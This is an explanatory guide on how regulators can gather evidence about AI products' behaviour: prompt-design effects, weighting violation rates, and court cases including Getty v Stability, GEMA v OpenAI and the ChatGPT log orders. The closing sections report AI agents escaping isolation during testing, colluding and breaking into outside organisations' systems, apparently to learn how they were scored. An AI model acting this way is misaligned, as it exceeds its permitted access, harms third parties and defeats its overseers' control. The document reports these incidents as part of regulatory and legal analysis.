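*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that changing only a prompt's formatting, such as its spacing and punctuation, without changing its meaning could shift the accuracy of one open model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were still sensitive to formatting. Formats that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another, so comparing two products with one fixed format could favour either of them.

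Rewording a prompt can also change how a model performs. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. In another study, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reports that the worst wordings are often unpredictable, so an investigator probably can't tell from reading a question whether its wording will make the app fail.

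Those figures come from old models, and newer ones seem less sensitive to prompt wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, with 12 prompt templates. They concluded that much of the reported sensitivity came from crude grading, in which programs that checked for exact wording marked correct answers as wrong when the model phrased them differently.

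Hua and colleagues measured performance on benchmarks, and a chatbot playing a human character may be more sensitive to how users ask whether it is human. An authority should measure that sensitivity on the app itself. It also has to check its grader on each wording of the question. A grader that searches for "I am human" will miss "Of course I'm real", and the authority could mistake the grader's failure for a difference in how the chatbot answers two wordings.

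One simple check is to ask the same thing from the opposite direction. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asks models both which of two things is larger and which is smaller. An investigator could ask the companion app both "Are you an AI?" and "Are you a person?". If the app tends to agree with whatever the user suggests, only the second question will reveal it.

### A rate belongs to a set of prompts

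A statement such as "the app denies being an AI 2% of the time" means nothing until the authority says which questions it asked. The overall rate is an average of the rates for different kinds of question, weighted by how common each kind is:

violation rate = sum over all kinds of (share of questions × violation rate for that kind)

Suppose users of the companion app ask in three ways.

| How the user asks | Share of questions | Denial rate | Contribution to the total |
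|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly, at the start | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Late in a long personal conversation | 9% | 2% | 0.18% |
| In distress, hoping for a person | 1% | 30% | 0.30% |
| All questions | 100% | | 0.57% |

The app's denial rate in ordinary use is about 0.6%. An investigator who tested equal numbers of each kind and simply counted the denials would report 10.7%. Both figures are correct, but only the first describes what users get. Under a rule that allows denials in up to 1% of conversations, the company would pass at 0.6% and fail badly at 10.7%.

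The investigator was still right to ask the third kind of question many times, because a sample that matched ordinary use would contain too few of them to measure their denial rate. Survey researchers over-sample a rare group for the same reason, then weight the results by its real share. Here only the company knows that share, and the whole case could depend on it. If distressed users asked 3% of the questions instead of 1%, and plain questions fell to 88%, the total denial rate would be almost 1.2% and the app would exceed the limit.

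### Building the set

The authority should begin with the people the rule protects. For the disclosure rule, they are people who sincerely want to know whether they are talking to an AI. The set of prompts should therefore include the ways such people ask, in the languages they use, early and late in conversations. It should leave out role-plays that the user set up. The authority should record why it made these choices, because the company's expert will probably attack them first.

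The best prompts are ones that people have actually typed. Without the company's records, investigators can look for such prompts in complaints, public forums and published prompt collections, but people are more likely to post a strange exchange than an ordinary one.

Prompts from a similar product can also mislead. In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the photo agency Getty wanted to show that people paste its captions into image generators like Stable Diffusion. It searched 470,000 prompts from users of its own generator and found 690 with at least five words matching a caption, or about 15 per 10,000. A sample of 10,000 prompts from Stable Diffusion's users contained only one match, "a flower in the middle of the desert", which people could easily think of without seeing the caption. Getty's witness accepted that the two groups of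 users behave differently.

Investigators then need several wordings of each question. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) classifies paraphrases by the kind of linguistic change they make and applies them to 120 tasks. An authority could use a similar scheme to avoid writing twenty versions that differ by one word. Rewording can't make an unusual question realistic, though. Getty had ChatGPT reword its captions, but the judge found no more evidence that real users typed the new versions than the old ones.

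Investigators can explore as much as they like before the counted test, as long as they keep the exploratory replies out of the count. Suppose the app denies being an AI in 1% of replies, however the question is worded. An investigator asks 200 questions ten times each and gets about 20 denials, spread over about 19 of the questions. If the investigator keeps only the replies to those 19 questions, the recorded rate will be 20 denials in 190 replies, or more than 10%. If the investigator asked the same 19 questions again, only about 1% of the new replies would be denials.

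The authority should fix the final set of prompts before the counted test begins and give a dated copy to someone outside the team. It should then send every prompt in the set and report every result. To find out later whether a company has fixed a fault or only blocked certain prompts, the authority needs a second set of new prompts from the same source. For example, Stability, the company behind Stable Diffusion, blocked the prompts that Getty said had produced copies of its photographs, and Getty dropped that part of its claim.

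### Forced outputs and foreseeable misuse

A company may respond to a recorded breach by saying that the tester forced it. This is obviously true if the tester typed "Repeat after me: I am a human being", because the app was repeating the words as instructed, not denying that it is an AI. In other cases, the tester has used *adversarial prompting*, which means wording a request to get past the system's safeguards, for example by disguising its purpose.

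The tester can reply that people misuse products and that companies are often legally expected to prepare for it. The EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. Once the Act's duties for providers of high-risk systems apply, those providers will have to assess the risks of such misuse.

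Whether an unusual prompt counts as fair evidence depends on the requirement. If a rule forbids an output outright, an odd question may still produce a breach, unless the rule's conditions exclude it. The invented disclosure rule covers only sincere questions, so an elaborate trick wouldn't prove a breach. The Pennsylvania investigator told a Character.AI chatbot "doctor" that he felt sad and empty. A real user might write the same thing, so the developer would struggle to argue that the prompt was unfair.

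A rule about a rate is much less favourable to the tester, because contrived prompts count only in proportion to how often people use them, which may be almost never. Giving them full weight would repeat the mistake behind the 10.7% figure.

The EU's ban on non-consensual intimate images falls in between, because in some cases it depends on whether the result was reasonably foreseeable. The authority would want to show that ordinary users could get the model to produce such images. Forum posts by people who had done so would be good evidence, but a technique that took a specialist a month to develop would not, at least until somebody published it.

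Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing themselves, so they can hardly call adversarial prompts unfair. But a single successful attack doesn't show neglect, so the authority should also report how much skill and time the attack took, how many attempts failed, and whether the provider already knew about the method. Contrived prompts are most useful as evidence that a statement is false, such as a company's assurance that nobody can bypass its filter.

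### Getty's captions and Stability's users

The Getty trial dealt with this dispute in detail. Getty's websites show pictures with a watermark bearing its name or that of its iStock brand. Stable Diffusion was trained on some of these pictures and sometimes produced images with a distorted version of the watermark. Getty sued Stability for trade mark infringement, among other things. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith first had to decide whether each version of the model had produced such an image for at least one user in the United Kingdom. One was enough because Stability hadn't argued that a few cases would be too trivial to matter.

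Getty's expert and solicitors produced more than 90 watermarked images from five versions of the model. Most of the prompts were Getty captions, captions reworded by ChatGPT, or imitations of Getty's house style, including its format for places and dates. Ms Varty, who selected or invented prompts for Getty, accepted that she only wanted watermarks and that absurd or ugly images wouldn't have deterred her. Stability's expert called the tests a "proof of existence", and both experts agreed that they showed the model could produce watermarks but not how likely it was to do so.

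The parties also agreed that a mere possibility wasn't enough and that the prompts had to represent real use. The judge found no evidence that any real user of Stable Diffusion had typed prompts of these three kinds, and she disregarded the results.

The judge accepted two short phrases as fair evidence. In August 2022, a user posted images on Reddit after asking for "vector art", and at least one clearly carried an iStock watermark. Someone else used "news photo" to make a picture of Donald Trump behind bars with a Getty watermark, although that came from a version outside the case. The judge inferred that British users would have typed these phrases too, and that at least one of those users had got a watermark from some of the early versions. Other evidence came from people who were simply surprised by what they got, including a user of version 2.1 who had asked for a "photo of two girls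 hugging".

Because Stability had trained the versions on different data, the judge reached a separate conclusion for each group.

| Versions | Getty's main tests | Real use after release | Watermarks the judge found UK users had received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.4 | Getty and iStock watermarks | User posts, messages to Stability, concessions by Stability | Getty and iStock |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Getty watermarks only | User posts from ordinary prompts, a concession by Stability | Getty only |
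| XL and 1.6 | None in 2,600 attempts | None | Neither |

Getty had one image that version XL had produced from a real prompt, but it dated from 4 March 2023, almost six weeks before the public release. The judge found that it came from a model still in development and was not evidence about the one the public used. For most of the 26 watermarked images that Getty had collected from real use, nobody had recorded the version. The judge inferred the version from the date in some cases and refused to in others.

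The 2,600 failed attempts hurt Getty's case. In separate experiments, Getty got one watermarked image from XL and three from 1.6, but it had used captions, a reworded caption and a prompt containing the words "Getty Images". The judge considered the failures alongside Stability's internal messages about removing watermarked pictures from the training data and the lack of complaints on Reddit. She concluded that the problem hadn't affected ordinary users of these versions after release.

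Stability's own tests had the opposite weakness. It drew 1,000 prompts at random from a public collection, ran them on four versions, and got no watermarks. The judge found that two of those versions, 1.4 and 2.1, had given watermarks to British users. Both experts thought the collection leaned towards artists, and Stability's expert accepted that the test probably underestimated the problem. Even with a perfectly representative sample, finding no watermarks in 1,000 independent prompts leaves a rate of up to 0.3% possible. By October 2022, users of Stability's DreamStudio website had made 170 million images, and 0.3% of those would be about half a million.

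Stability held more than 243 million images that DreamStudio users had made, which would have been better evidence. Its solicitors said that transferring and storing them would be slow and very expensive, and Getty didn't pursue them. The judge said that Getty couldn't now complain that the outcome might have been different with them.

Getty proved only limited trade mark infringement, by versions 1.x and 2.x of Stability's model. In a December 2025 High Court of Justice ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge refused Stability permission to appeal against the findings about British users. She allowed Getty to appeal on a separate copyright question, and Hogan Lovells' case summary, *United Kingdom*, lists that appeal as pending.

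Under a rule that forbids the output itself, an investigator's own test should be enough, so an authority wouldn't always have to find a real user. Getty needed one partly because it had framed its claim around normal use in the United Kingdom. Stability had also argued that images made by Getty's own agents couldn't infringe because Getty had consented to them, but the judge didn't need to decide the point.

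### Simple questions in Munich

A week after the Getty judgment, a court in Munich accepted tests that used much plainer prompts. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA's lawyers gave ChatGPT prompts like "What are the lyrics of [song title]?" and "Please also give me the first verse". ChatGPT replied with altered versions of the lyrics.

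The headnotes published with LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) state that the operator is liable because it controls the infringing act. That control can pass to a user who provokes an output, but this doesn't happen with simple prompts. The court rejected OpenAI's argument that the user who enters the prompt produces the output (argument described in the court's press release, reproduced in PwC's *LG München Urteil GEMA gegen Open AI*). The court also held that comparing the original lyrics with the answer to a simple prompt can prove that the model memorised them.

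GEMA's lawyers put their simple questions to both the standard chatbot with GPT-4 and custom assistants based on GPT-4o. For the custom assistants, they had switched off web search and told each one that it was an expert who knew all lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and completely. Switching off search made sense for proving what the model had memorised, because the words might otherwise have come from a website. The GPT-4 conversations are better evidence of what ordinary users receive. The published judgment lists an appeal to Munich's Higher Regional Court but no decision on it.

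The same court ruled largely for GEMA again in July 2026, against the music generator Suno. This time the prompts contained much more. LG München I (2026) records that GEMA's side entered the complete original lyrics, the title and a musical style, and sent the same prompt 4 to 176 times per song. GEMA then chose the output that showed the infringement most strikingly. It argued that users often enter real lyrics, as forum and social media posts showed, and that the words leave most of the melody open. It also said its other attempts had produced infringing music.

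### The New York Times and the hacking accusation

OpenAI objected most forcefully to contrived prompts in New York, where The New York Times sued it in December 2023. The newspaper's complaint included 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from its articles. In a February 2024 motion, OpenAI said the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products, had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" and had used deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use. The Times replied that it had simply given the model the opening words or sentences of its articles.

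Whether the number of attempts matters depends on what the Times is trying to prove. A model is extremely unlikely to reproduce several paragraphs word for word by luck, so the examples are good evidence that it had memorised the articles, even if most attempts failed. They are weak evidence that readers use ChatGPT to avoid paying for the newspaper, because someone who can paste in the beginning of an article may already have the rest. If 100 examples took 20,000 attempts, even prompts designed to reproduce articles succeeded only 0.5% of the time.

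In April 2025 the judge allowed the main copyright claims to proceed. The ruling didn't settle whether the prompts were fair, because at this stage an American court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The news organisations later obtained an order for 20 million ChatGPT logs, partly to answer the hacking accusation.

### Whether a tester has to reveal the failures

Authors in the California case *Tremblay v. OpenAI* faced a similar accusation. They said that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books, and they attached to their complaint some prompts asking for summaries of the books, with ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI demanded their account settings and the results they had left out. In June 2024, a magistrate judge ordered the authors to hand over both (Duane Morris, *California Federal Court Rejects AI Class Action Plaintiffs' Cherry-Picking*, 2024). The authors had said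 that OpenAI could run its own tests, but according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), the judge answered that nobody could replicate the authors' tests without the exact settings and prompts.

The district judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, reversed the order in August. American law protects material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit, and it protects their opinions more strongly than the facts they collect. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs* (2024) quotes her as calling such opinions "virtually undiscoverable". The prompts revealed how the lawyers thought about the case, so the failed tests and the settings had the stronger protection. Mealey's *After Dismissing UCL Claim, Judge Relieves Plaintiffs Of ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that the plaintiffs hadn't given up this protection by putting some results in their complaint.

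The district judge's view of the law prevailed, but the magistrate judge had the better argument about evidence, because the other side can't assess a selected result without knowing what the lawyers selected it from. The ruling doesn't settle the matter for every American case. Inside Class Actions' *The Discoverability of Artificial Intelligence Prompts* (2026) concludes from a handful of recent decisions that whether prompts and outputs are discoverable depends on whether they count as lawyers' work product.

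An authority shouldn't count on this protection. In federal civil cases, an expert who testifies for one side normally has to disclose the facts and data behind the opinion, including any failed tests the expert considered. In criminal cases, the Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to hand over important evidence that favours the accused. A thousand honest answers from the companion app could well qualify as such evidence if the charge depended on how often it lied. A company facing a fine under the AI Act can inspect the Commission's file, subject to limits for confidential material.

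### What to disclose about failed attempts

Even where the law lets a tester keep failures secret, a court needs to know about them to judge the successes properly. In GEMA's tests of Suno, which makes two recordings for each prompt, 176 prompts for one song produced 352 recordings, while four prompts for another produced eight. If each recording had a 1% chance of being strikingly similar to the original, GEMA would have had a 97% chance of getting at least one such recording from the 352, but only about an 8% chance from the eight. A judge who heard only the closest match for each song couldn't tell that one had been picked from 352 recordings and the other from eight. The judgment does give the number of prompts for every song, so readers can take it into account.

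A testing team should disclose every prompt it sent and every answer it received, along with when and how many times it sent each prompt, through which account and with what settings. This includes trial runs, attempts by colleagues and requests that ended in an error. If the team dropped a prompt, it should say when and why. It should also say who wrote the prompts and what that person was trying to achieve, since Ms Varty's answers about this did much to undermine Getty's tests.

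Failed attempts to make a chatbot deny being an AI can also help the authority. If a company says that any chatbot will deny it when pushed hard enough, the authority can show how rarely a competitor's app did so when asked the same questions. If denials stop after a certain date, the failed attempts help show when the company changed something.

Making some prompts public could help people get around a system's safeguards. The authority can give these prompts to the court and the company in confidence, and publish a general description of them with the number of attempts and the results.

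## Evidence from real use and from the company's records

When investigators test the companion app, they record only the denials it makes to them. To prove that the app deceived members of the public, and how many, the authority needs records of what it told them. Some outputs are public, because users post them or the service publishes them automatically, but most exist only on the provider's servers. The provider's advertisements, internal test reports and accounts of accidents also contain evidence of its own conduct.

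### Counting Grok's images on X

xAI's chatbot Grok has an account on the social network X. A user can reply to somebody's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posts the result where anyone can see it. From late December 2025, large numbers of users asked it to undress women and children in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

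The estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The Center, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as photorealistic and sexualised. Applying that share to all the images gives 3,002,712. To identify sexualised images of children, the researchers combined AI with a manual check that the person was clearly under 18. They found 101 in the sample, which scales up to 23,338 across all the images.

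These totals are less exact than they look. Sampling error alone adds little uncertainty to the larger one, which has a 95% Wilson interval of 2.97 to 3.03 million. The estimate for images that appear to depict children rests on only 101 cases, so its interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The AI tool is a bigger source of error. The Center gives its accuracy as an *F1 score* of 95%. This score combines precision, which is the share of flags that are right, with sensitivity:

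F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

If precision and sensitivity are both 95%, the false flags and missed cases cancel out, and the total stays at 3 million. But a precision of 91% and a sensitivity of 99.4% also give an F1 of 95%, and would make the true total about 2.75 million. If those two figures were swapped, it would be about 3.28 million. The tool's mistakes could therefore shift the estimate about nine times as far as chance could, though it would still be in the millions.

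An authority would have more trouble with the Center's definition of sexualised material. The Center counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, as well as sexual poses. It didn't collect the prompts or the original photographs, so it couldn't tell whether the person had consented, whether the original was already sexualised, or whether there had been an original at all. Whether an image falls under the EU's ban on non-consensual intimate images, which didn't yet apply in January, depends on facts like these. The Center estimated how much sexualised material Grok published, and an unknown share of it would break such a rule.

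Conger and colleagues got a lower figure from a larger sample. They used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images from the first week of January, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The two estimates are compatible, since the Center also counted men and children and covered two more days.

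### What a different sample can show

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the European non-governmental organisation AI Forensics, covers an overlapping week and captures some of what the Center missed. It draws on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and a separate set of 20,000 images that Grok generated. Nearly all the posts were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies the person calling on Grok hadn't written the original post. This suggests that the people in the pictures often hadn't asked for the changes, although many of the posts were questions unrelated to images.

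An individual thread can prove a specific violation, which a percentage cannot do, because the thread preserves the victim's post, the request and the output together. In one thread, a teenager had posted a picture of herself with a harmless request. Other users then asked Grok to sexualise the picture, and it complied.

Of the 20,000 images, 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud examined these by hand and found 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. The figure in the Center's sample was 0.5%, but the Center used a broader definition of a sexualised image and covered more of January.

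One of Google's Gemini models classified the images, and Bouchaud confirmed the main proportions by looking at 100 of them. This is a weak check because the sample is so small. If 53 of 100 images show minimal attire, the true share could be anywhere from 43% to 63%.

An authority couldn't extrapolate from the 53% as the Center did from its 65%, because Bouchaud doesn't describe the images as a random sample and makes no claim beyond the data collected. The images also came from only 8,500 users, and images requested by the same person tend to be alike, so they carry less information than 20,000 independent ones would.

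Later accounts have confused the two collections. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) attributes the 53% to the 50,000 posts. AI Forensics' policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes all 50,000 posts as requests for images, whereas Bouchaud had found that at least a quarter of them asked for images. If an authority repeated either mistake in a decision, the company could easily point out the error on appeal.

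| Study | Images examined | Dates | Finding | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random 20,000 of 4.6 million | 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualised | Prompts, originals, consent |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men |
| Bouchaud | 20,000, not described as random | 25 December to 1 January | 53% in minimal attire | Most of the January surge |

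All three studies count only what Grok posted on X. Its separate app and website let users make images in private. According to AI Forensics, the share of images on X showing minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January, after X restricted the feature, but people could still produce far more explicit material elsewhere. In two thousand conversations with Grok that the group examined, the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Outsiders can see only the conversations that have somehow become accessible, so this finding doesn't give a rate for private use.

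Public images also disappear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, so an authority that began collecting that day would have missed most of them.

Public evidence was nevertheless enough to start official investigations. Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The European Commission extended an order requiring X to keep its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. X's records could supply the prompts, original photographs and account details missing from the public evidence.

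### What conversation logs add

The companion app's conversations are private, so its provider's logs are the best evidence of what it told people. Suppose the provider has logs of 5 million conversations from October, and the authority obtains a random sample of 100,000. In 4,000 of these, the user sincerely asks whether the app is an AI, and in 26 of those 4,000 the app denies it. The authority can show that these 26 conversations contained a false answer, and can estimate that about 1,300 of all the October conversations did, with a 95% interval from about 900 to 1,900.

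The logs also let the authority estimate the overall denial rate, which testers can't do from outside. In the earlier example, that rate depended on how many users ask in distress, which only the company knew. A random sample of real conversations contains each kind of question in its true proportion, so the authority doesn't have to weight the results. If each log records which version of the model answered, the authority can calculate a separate rate for each version.

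Getting this evidence means reading conversations that people believed were private. An American court has had to decide when that is justified.

### The order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and the other news organisations suing OpenAI wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles for ordinary users, which they couldn't learn from prompts the Times had written itself. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes their request for users' conversations. In July 2025 the plaintiffs asked the court for 120 million of the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI kept. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, and the plaintiffs accepted, reserving the right to ask for more. In October OpenAI instead offered to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

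Under that offer, the plaintiffs would have had to trust OpenAI's search. If the search terms missed an article that ChatGPT had lightly reworded, the plaintiffs would not have known. They would also have lost the conversations unrelated to their articles, which they needed to work out how common copying was.

On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She held that even conversations without copied text could be relevant, because OpenAI was relying on *fair use*, a defence in American copyright law that depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market.

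OpenAI objected that the order invaded its users' privacy. In a letter to the judge quoted by Willison (2025), it said that courts don't let people who sue Google "dig through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users". The comparison has some force, since most of the 20 million conversations have nothing to do with the plaintiffs. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* adds that the judge had relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another case, and argues that this set no precedent.

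District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He found the privacy protections sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting what the plaintiffs could do with the data. OpenAI cited no authority requiring the magistrate judge to choose the least burdensome method. It had relied on a case about secretly recorded phone calls, but Judge Stein pointed out that ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily and that nobody questioned its right to keep them.

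A public authority could use similar arguments to obtain a sample, though in Europe it would also have to satisfy data protection law. Removing identities makes the logs less useful as evidence, because they can then show how often something happened but not to whom. If account numbers are also removed, investigators cannot tell whether a hundred violations involved a hundred users or one person who tried a hundred times. An authority could ask the company to replace each account number with a random code, which would let the authority count users without learning who they are.

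### What the plaintiffs received

The two sides disagree about what happened next, and most of the detail comes from the plaintiffs. In a July 2026 motion asking the court to punish OpenAI, News Plaintiffs (2026) say the company delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, over a thousand per conversation. Judge Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, about a month before the deadline for gathering evidence. Heavy redaction could easily defeat the purpose of such a sample, because the names and places that a privacy tool removes are often what make a news article recognisable.

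The sample also had gaps. In May 2025 Judge Wang had ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise delete. According to News Plaintiffs, OpenAI still let more than a million of the selected conversations, about 5%, be deleted before it produced the sample. It replaced these with other conversations, and replaced a further 731,402 because of a processing error. The plaintiffs argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web.

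Gaps like these can matter even in a very large sample. If 20 million randomly chosen conversations contained no text copied from articles, the true rate would probably be below one in 6.7 million. But suppose that 2,000 of the 19 million surviving conversations contain copied text, and another million are missing. The rate for the original sample could then be anywhere from 0.01%, if none of the missing conversations contained copied text, to about 5%, if all of them did. A rate of 5% is absurd, but ruling out less extreme rates requires knowing why the conversations disappeared. Users who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might have been especially likely to delete those conversations.

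The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of hiding that it could search its logs. In May 2025 a company witness told the court that OpenAI had no way to search a large set of logs for particular content. News Plaintiffs say that when the same witness was questioned again in April 2026, he or she revealed that OpenAI had already run such searches. They also learned that OpenAI had another 78 million conversations with identities removed. OpenAI had told the court that these came from the same pool of data as the 20 million.

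The motion also accuses OpenAI of destroying almost all its API logs and billions of consumer conversations that users had deleted or chosen not to save. OpenAI had fought the preservation order, arguing that it overrode those users' choices.

In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. Later logs would be weak evidence of how often ChatGPT did so before the filter.

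The plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs and to find that the full records would have shown substantial and systematic copying. In its August reply, OpenAI accused the news organisations of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI also says it complied with the order to produce the sample. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial.

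An authority should find out what a company stores before negotiating over a sample. It can ask an engineer who has a duty to answer truthfully which logs exist, how long the company keeps them and which searches its staff already run. The news organisations first asked for ChatGPT's logs in May 2024 and, by their account, did not get a direct answer until almost two years later.

### The logs that the AI Act will require

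OpenAI kept its logs for its own purposes. The AI Act will require some companies to keep records, but only for high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for *deployers*, the organisations that use the system. Each has to keep only the logs it controls. Article 21 lets a national authority obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request.

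The July amendments postponed these duties and the documentation duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

Even then, the logs may not contain what an authority needs. The Act specifies minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The provider of a hiring tool could argue that timestamps and error messages are enough. But an authority couldn't learn from these that the tool passed 48% of men and 36% of women. It would need each applicant's result and sex, and the employer may have avoided recording sex to prevent discrimination.

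Six months is also a short time to keep logs. If a rejected applicant complains after eight months, the provider and the employer may both have lawfully deleted theirs. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an authority may still be able to prove how the system was designed to work, even if the logs of what it did are gone.

The companion app probably isn't a high-risk system, so none of these duties would apply to it. An authority investigating the app would depend on the records the company chose to keep, or on an early order to preserve records, like the one the Commission gave X.

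### Advertised accuracy and test results

Sometimes the company's own public statement is the violation, and the authority only has to show that it is false or unsupported. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission brought such a case against Workado, an Arizona company that sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, close to the 50% that guessing would score on an even mix of human and AI texts.

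Testing 100 texts would be more than enough to prove a gap that wide. A tool that is right 98% of the time would make about two mistakes, and one that is right 53% of the time would make about 47.

A fair test uses the kinds of text that the advertisement covered, and this matters more than the number of texts. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the tool to classify academic writing but told customers the tool had been trained on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. If Workado had advertised 98% accuracy on student essays only, a poor result on blog posts wouldn't have contradicted the claim.

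Workado settled, so no court examined the testing. The FTC's final order, from August 2025, bars the company from making claims about how well such products work unless it has reliable evidence at the time, and requires it to keep that evidence. An authority can also compare a company's public claims with what its own tests had shown when it made them. The FTC doesn't need to prove that a company knew its advertising was false, but under a law that requires knowledge, the case could depend on the dates of the internal test results.

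### Agents that entered other organisations' systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. That same summer, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Both cases involved *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers.

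Such admissions are good evidence that the intrusions happened and that the company's models were responsible, since a company has little reason to invent a story that harms it. They are weaker evidence of the causes, because the company decides what to investigate and what to publish. The organisations whose systems the agents entered should have their own records, which could confirm the dates and the extent of the damage independently of the AI companies.

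METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI incident and published its findings in August. Its researchers had spent six days at OpenAI's offices with limited access. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. Server records can support a count of agents fairly directly, but inferring motive requires interpreting what the agents wrote, and agents' accounts of their own actions aren't always reliable.

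California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI's disclosure shows that the attack happened, but not that anyone could have foreseen it. To prove that it was foreseeable, the state will probably need internal records, such as the results of earlier tests, any warnings from staff, and the decisions managers made after reading them.

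The European Union's AI Office has also sent both companies formal requests for information, because it judged the documents they had provided voluntarily to be insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a report by Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the office's first requests went to providers of the most advanced models, which she didn't name, and dealt with security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

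In December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had entered any organisations based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies, so neither company faced formal proceedings under the AI Act on 6 December, when Stanciuc was writing.

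### Whether the AI Act covers testing

Even a complete record of the intrusions wouldn't settle whether the AI Act applied to them. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before the provider puts it on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question about the two cases.

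The Commission can answer that the systemic risks covered by Article 55 include those that may stem from a model's development, release or use. On this reading, the violation would be the company's failure to assess the danger properly before the break-in, rather than the break-in itself. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter have described the possible case in those terms. The companies can reply that Article 55 binds only providers, and that a company becomes a model's provider only when it puts the model on the market.

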